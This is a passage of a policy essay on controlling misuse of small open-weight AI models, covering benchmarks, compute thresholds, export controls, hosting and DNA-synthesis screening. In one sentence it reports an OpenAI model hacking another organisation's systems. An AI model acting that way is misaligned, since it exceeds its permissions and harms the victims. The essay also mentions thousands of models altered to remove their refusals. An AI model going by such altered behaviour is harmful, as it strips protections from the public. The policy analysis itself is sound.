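A fixed limit on total risk would catch the slow build-up, but used alone it would also block models that add almost no risk. If ten models were already public, an eleventh of equal ability could exceed the limit while adding almost nothing, so blocking it would mostly hurt honest users. OpenAI's pair of questions is better than either test alone. The first sets a limit that doesn't change when competitors release models, and the second shows what withholding a particular model would achieve. The limit has to come first, though, and developers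 have to choose it before they reach it. Wallace and colleagues already thought it possible that even small open models would reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### What proxy benchmarks leave out

Most of these assessments rely on proxy benchmarks, which are safe to run and easy to repeat. They measure what a model can answer, but a person's success also depends on many other things. Reflection says that its molecular biology scores don't establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's work. It also left out 172 of the 279 questions in the virology test because they need images, although a novice whose experiment has failed may well want to show the model a photograph.

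Average scores can understate what a persistent user might get. On one biological design task, Beam averaged 27.9%, but 51.6% when only the best of three attempts counted. Meta counted a hacking challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, but used averages for biology. The difference makes some sense, because a hacker can usually see whether an attempt worked, while a novice in biology often can't tell the best of three answers from the worst.

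Multiple-choice tests are also a poor measure of how often a model makes things up, which Wallace and colleagues list among the factors their comparison left out. On short factual questions, the smaller Apertus model gave a correct answer 15.2% of the time and a false one 71.5% of the time. That may make it less useful to an attacker than its score on hazardous knowledge suggests, so a benchmark score can overstate the danger as well as understate it.

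The verdicts also depend on what kind of attacker the developer assumes. OpenAI assumed one who could spend more than a million dollars, while Reflection assumed a beginner with five hours. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers describe the attacker before they test, much as medical researchers register a trial plan in advance. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Readers could then see that a result for a beginner with one afternoon doesn't apply to a biology graduate with a year. Zhang notes that, even with such a description, tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

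## What law and physical safeguards can still control

Once people have downloaded a model, no regulator or developer can delete every copy. A government could criminalize keeping a copy, but police would have to search private computers for a file that works offline. The practical controls apply either before release, to the training and publication of models, or outside the computer, where an attacker needs materials, equipment or other people. Only the second kind can do much about a model already in circulation, and most of those controls are late and cover only part of the market.

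### Training-compute thresholds

Regulators often use training compute, the number of calculations that went into training a model, to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The usual estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 8B, therefore needs:

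6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Even a 30-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 56 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The European Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk because of its abilities, but it would need evidence about that particular model.

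A threshold low enough to cover the 8-billion-parameter model would also cover hundreds of others. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), at least 324 models had probably passed 10²³ operations by May 2025. A fixed threshold would also cover more models every year, because developers keep training larger ones. In Epoch's middle forecast, the number of notable models above 10²⁶ operations grows from about 10 in 2026 to more than 200 in 2030. Yet a fixed threshold would still miss most small models, even as they gain abilities that used to require large ones.

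### The computing that misuse takes

Governments could also try to limit the computing available for running models, as American export controls on chips partly aim to do. Puri tested whether such limits could stop digital crime. He took four kinds of campaign from real cases and assumed that the attacker used models of under 30 billion parameters:

- a disinformation campaign the size of a Brexit-related network of automated accounts, which posted about 65,000 messages in two weeks
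- fraudulent emails to about 1,000 employees, based on a 2015 case in which the company Ubiquiti lost more than $46 million
- live telephone fraud in a cloned voice
- about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail

Puri measured the computing needed for each piece of text, sound or imagery on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He then used the results to estimate the computing needed for whole campaigns, varying the uncertain quantities. One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra was powerful enough for much of the estimated range for every campaign, and American export controls covered neither chip. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, provided more computing power than even his highest estimates required.

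He then compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI in business and research. He reports that all five needed more computing than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would restrict legitimate users first.

His figures support a weaker version of that claim. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total for the disinformation campaign follows from his assumptions about the campaign's size. The table compares that total with his estimates for the legitimate uses.

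| Task | Trillion operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day of email for fraud at a 1,000-person organisation | 100 to 1,000 |
| Disinformation campaign | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Recognising objects for four hours in a self-driving car | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation system once | 1 million to 10 million |

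A limit that stopped the campaign would also stop the other three uses, though not the call centre or the email filter. The ranges overlap so much that no limit could separate fraud from ordinary work. Puri accepts that limits on computing can still restrain misuse that does more harm as it grows, such as mass surveillance. Such limits would do little against someone who needs a few good answers about a pathogen.

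### Rules on publication

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free, open-source models from most of the technical documentation it requires of others, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, whose developers must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most small local models stay below the compute threshold for systemic risk, so their developers don't have these additional duties.

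*Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that Europe could end up scrutinizing closed models rigorously and equally capable open ones very little. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission order a company to withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, that could stop official downloads but would not affect the copies people already had.

Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that members of the US House introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models after an OpenAI model hacked another organisation's systems. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*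 (Stan, 2026). A power to block a model could prevent its release, but a shutdown order works only on a model that runs on somebody's servers.

Other lawmakers want more American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote them and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that as of mid-October the government had no general ban and was relying on narrower measures, such as limits on what public bodies may buy. These measures could keep Chinese models out of government offices but would not stop people from running them on private laptops.

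The Trump administration also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. It had not published the framework by October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

### Export controls on weights

American export law has mostly not restricted open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, but *The Open Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, links this exclusion partly to the backlash against a Californian AI safety bill.

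The government first applied export controls to a model on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The legal basis is uncertain. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a question to its model and gets an answer.

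The order worked because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and Lawfare reports that the company advertised the model's borderless access. An American order had no power over that release. A model on a laptop is even harder to control, because the questions and answers stay on the machine and cross no border.

Khawam argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. These could include a closed model's weights, before anyone publishes or steals them, and the supply of advanced chips. Toner calls chip controls useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight graphics cards in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the huge clusters that train frontier models. Slowing frontier developers could also slow the small models that learn from their work.

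By contrast, the *Just Security* article calls controls on open models porous and warns that they could disrupt innovation and weaken American influence. It recommends that governments assess each model's risk and choose a suitable form of release. A 2026 article, also in *Just Security*, accepts that controls may gain time but doubts that they can succeed once developers on every continent share and adapt open weights.

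The American government has tried to restrict software before. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that it limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This history shows how hard it is to contain software, but it is a weaker guide to the danger of AI models, because encryption mainly protects its users, while a capable model might help some of its users attack other people.

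### Hosting sites

Most people get open models from a few websites, so those sites have some control over what spreads. Hugging Face, the main one, can restrict access to models that someone trained for harmful purposes. NPR still found more than 6,000 models there whose makers had used one popular technique to stop them from refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024. Some people have good reasons to use such models. Security researchers test defences with them, and police can use them to simulate an attack.

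Removing a file from a website makes it harder to find but seldom eliminates every copy. Puri's paper describes DeepNude, a program released in 2019 that made fake nude images from photographs of clothed people. Users downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies appeared on other sites after the original page closed. The developer of a tool that removes refusals from AI models told NPR he was already working to keep it available if the large sites took such models down.

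Hosting rules are most useful against casual misuse. A person who has to search obscure sites for an altered model may give up, download a bad copy or attract attention by asking for help. Someone more patient will find one, and a site's new rules can't affect files that people have already saved.

### What restrictions would cost

Restrictions on publishing small models would reduce competition, in addition to taking some privacy from home users and denying outside researchers access to the weights. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models and said that lower AI costs benefit companies in many sectors (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its members have a commercial interest in cheap models, but so do smaller companies and poorer countries. *Beyond the binary*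 cites nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on the software site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. It also notes that little direct research exists on how much advanced open models add to the economy.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that, to keep an ability from spreading, a government would have to license open models, then access to hosted ones, and perhaps control the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop. A narrow rule for models that had failed a specific danger test would be much less burdensome than one for all open-weight models, but it would depend on tests that can miss dangers and that developers interpret differently.

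### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who is buying. This screening applies wherever the customer got the idea. A laptop model can give someone a plan without anyone noticing, but if the plan requires synthetic DNA, that person has to order it from a supplier.

The United States replaced its DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that the standards agency NIST has checked, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New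 benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals, so it leaves out the self-taught attacker working alone. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about a quarter of human-pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. Suppliers that also serve federally funded customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it. Specialists quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, noted that the rules apply only in the United States and don't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that NIST may not have enough money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also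 pointed out that people can alter an organism without ordering its DNA from a supplier.

Congress could extend screening to private buyers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require screening by every supplier selling to American customers, along with audits and realistic tests. The House has its own bill. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, among those calling for a law. Suppliers that screen have a reason to want one, because they currently compete with firms that save money by not screening.

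In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report that Britain's screening guidance is voluntary and that New Zealand's bill has stalled over a separate dispute about genetic modification. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require screening and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, but they don't expect it to be adopted until 2027. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers have joined an industry group whose members promise to screen. Mehta and Hopkins think an American law covering the whole market could affect about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

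Practice is well behind these plans. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have a screening system that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without saying so. But Zakaria and colleagues also cite a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders for an invented customer that should have raised suspicion, and most members of the industry group failed too. They compare biosecurity to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Screening works best when customer checks, export licences and laboratory oversight catch what it misses.

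### Materials, intent and public health

Governments control some other ingredients of an attack more firmly than they control DNA. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges nearly every country to declare and limit certain chemicals. EU law largely bars private buyers from getting the most concerning ingredients of home-made explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. American rules restrict who may hold or transfer listed pathogens and toxins. All of these rules rely on lists, and many chemicals with everyday uses are unlisted or hard to police. Puri also recommends guarding raw materials but calls identifying the critical ones a formidable challenge.

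A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk biology includes monitoring of AI dangers. Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the head of the National Institutes of Health as saying that the policy holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable. That would help with an insider at a laboratory, but a person who belongs to no institution has nobody overseeing them.

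Police can still look for evidence of intent, though a careful person working alone would leave much less of it. Using a local model hides a person's questions, but not their purchases, test runs or conversations with other people. NPR describes someone who told a pro-ISIS chat room, which a counter-extremism group was watching, that they had used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives. In the Palm Springs bombing, prosecutors said that another man had supplied chemicals, which gave investigators another person to trace.

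The law can also punish some preparation for attacks without restricting models. Britain's Terrorism Act makes it a crime to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, whether it comes from a book or a chatbot. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a 1995 US bill that originally would have criminalised any description of bomb-making on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime by giving instructions. A similar rule for AI would cover someone who prepared a model for a particular attacker, but probably not someone who published a general-purpose one.

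If all of this fails, public health measures have to limit the damage. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and developing treatments that work against many viruses, so that doctors don't have to wait for one designed for the new threat. These measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so they would be worth having even if AI never contributed to an attack.

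### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer begins when frontier models show, or are clearly about to show, a dangerous ability, and ends when people can run a model with that ability themselves. To lengthen it, she says, developers can delay open releases for a limited time, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous abilities so that preparation starts earlier.

AI models that run on a gaming graphics card trail the most advanced models by roughly six to twelve months in measured performance, but the lag could be about two years for realistic work. Most of the physical safeguards take longer to put in place.

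| Measure | Start | Expected finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US screening for federally funded buyers | Executive order, May 2025 | Full force, October 2027 | 29 months |
| US screening for all buyers | Senate bill, January 2026 | Binding rules, early 2028 at best | About two years |
| EU screening law | Proposal, December 2025 | Adoption, 2027 | One to two years, before it takes effect |
| Screening by over 80% of suppliers worldwide | Strategy, June 2026 | 2030 | At least three and a half years |

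The second date assumes NTI's timetable, in which Congress passes a law early in 2027 and the government writes rules within a year. The last row is a target from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by then. Earlier policy moved even more slowly. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, begin their history in 2002, when researchers showed they could build a virus from synthetic DNA. The government published its first voluntary guidance eight years later.

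Computer security can improve faster, but hospitals, schools and power companies may need years to replace old systems. Toner's suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure and building the abilities of new frontier models into defensive software before attackers get equivalent models. Defenders could do some of this within a year, though probably not everywhere.

A government that waits for a frontier model to show a dangerous ability before it starts work on a safeguard will usually finish after small home models have the same ability. It can start earlier, because a screening law applies to customers whichever model they used, including models released years after the law takes effect. Screening was already worth doing before anyone worried about chatbots, and the delay since then has used up much of the time that the lag between frontier and home models could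 have provided.

Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens. If home models lag frontier models by about a year, it would have ended in 2026, before the new American screening policy came out. The laboratory trial suggests that the buffer may end later, because the frontier models of 2025 didn't clearly help beginners with practical work. But nobody can rely on this extra time, since newer models make fewer of the mistakes that misled the participants. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

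### The case for restricting release

People who would rather restrict release see the slow progress of physical safeguards as a reason to hold models back. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose strategy Toner criticises, want governments to track advanced chips, secure the weights of models that could do catastrophic harm, and require safeguards against misuse. They see these as lasting controls to keep such models from terrorists. Toner would accept a delay but not a permanent ban.

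*Beyond the binary* takes a more moderate position, proposing tiers of openness in which developers publish weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. At present, one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes a similar one after little testing. *Beyond the binary* also argues that the lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove that open models are safe, because a model's dangers might become clear only after people have misused it.

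Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions burden companies that have harmed nobody, and that a single barrier fails as soon as somebody finds a cheaper way to train models. They would spread protection across many institutions, but they concede that the American government has been poor at this kind of work. That concession supports the case for restrictions, because DNA screening offers little protection while most suppliers have no visible screening system.

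A temporary restriction could answer some of these objections. A government could hold back only the models that gave novices substantial help in a serious test, and let the restriction expire once screening covered private buyers. Officials would then have a deadline, and open-source developers would have a reason to support the screening law. However, many of the strongest small models come from China, so a delay that bound only American companies would mostly lead people to download foreign models instead. Z.ai's two-week pause over GLM-5.3 shows that a Chinese developer may hold back a dangerous model voluntarily, but two weeks is far too short to build any of the safeguards in the table.
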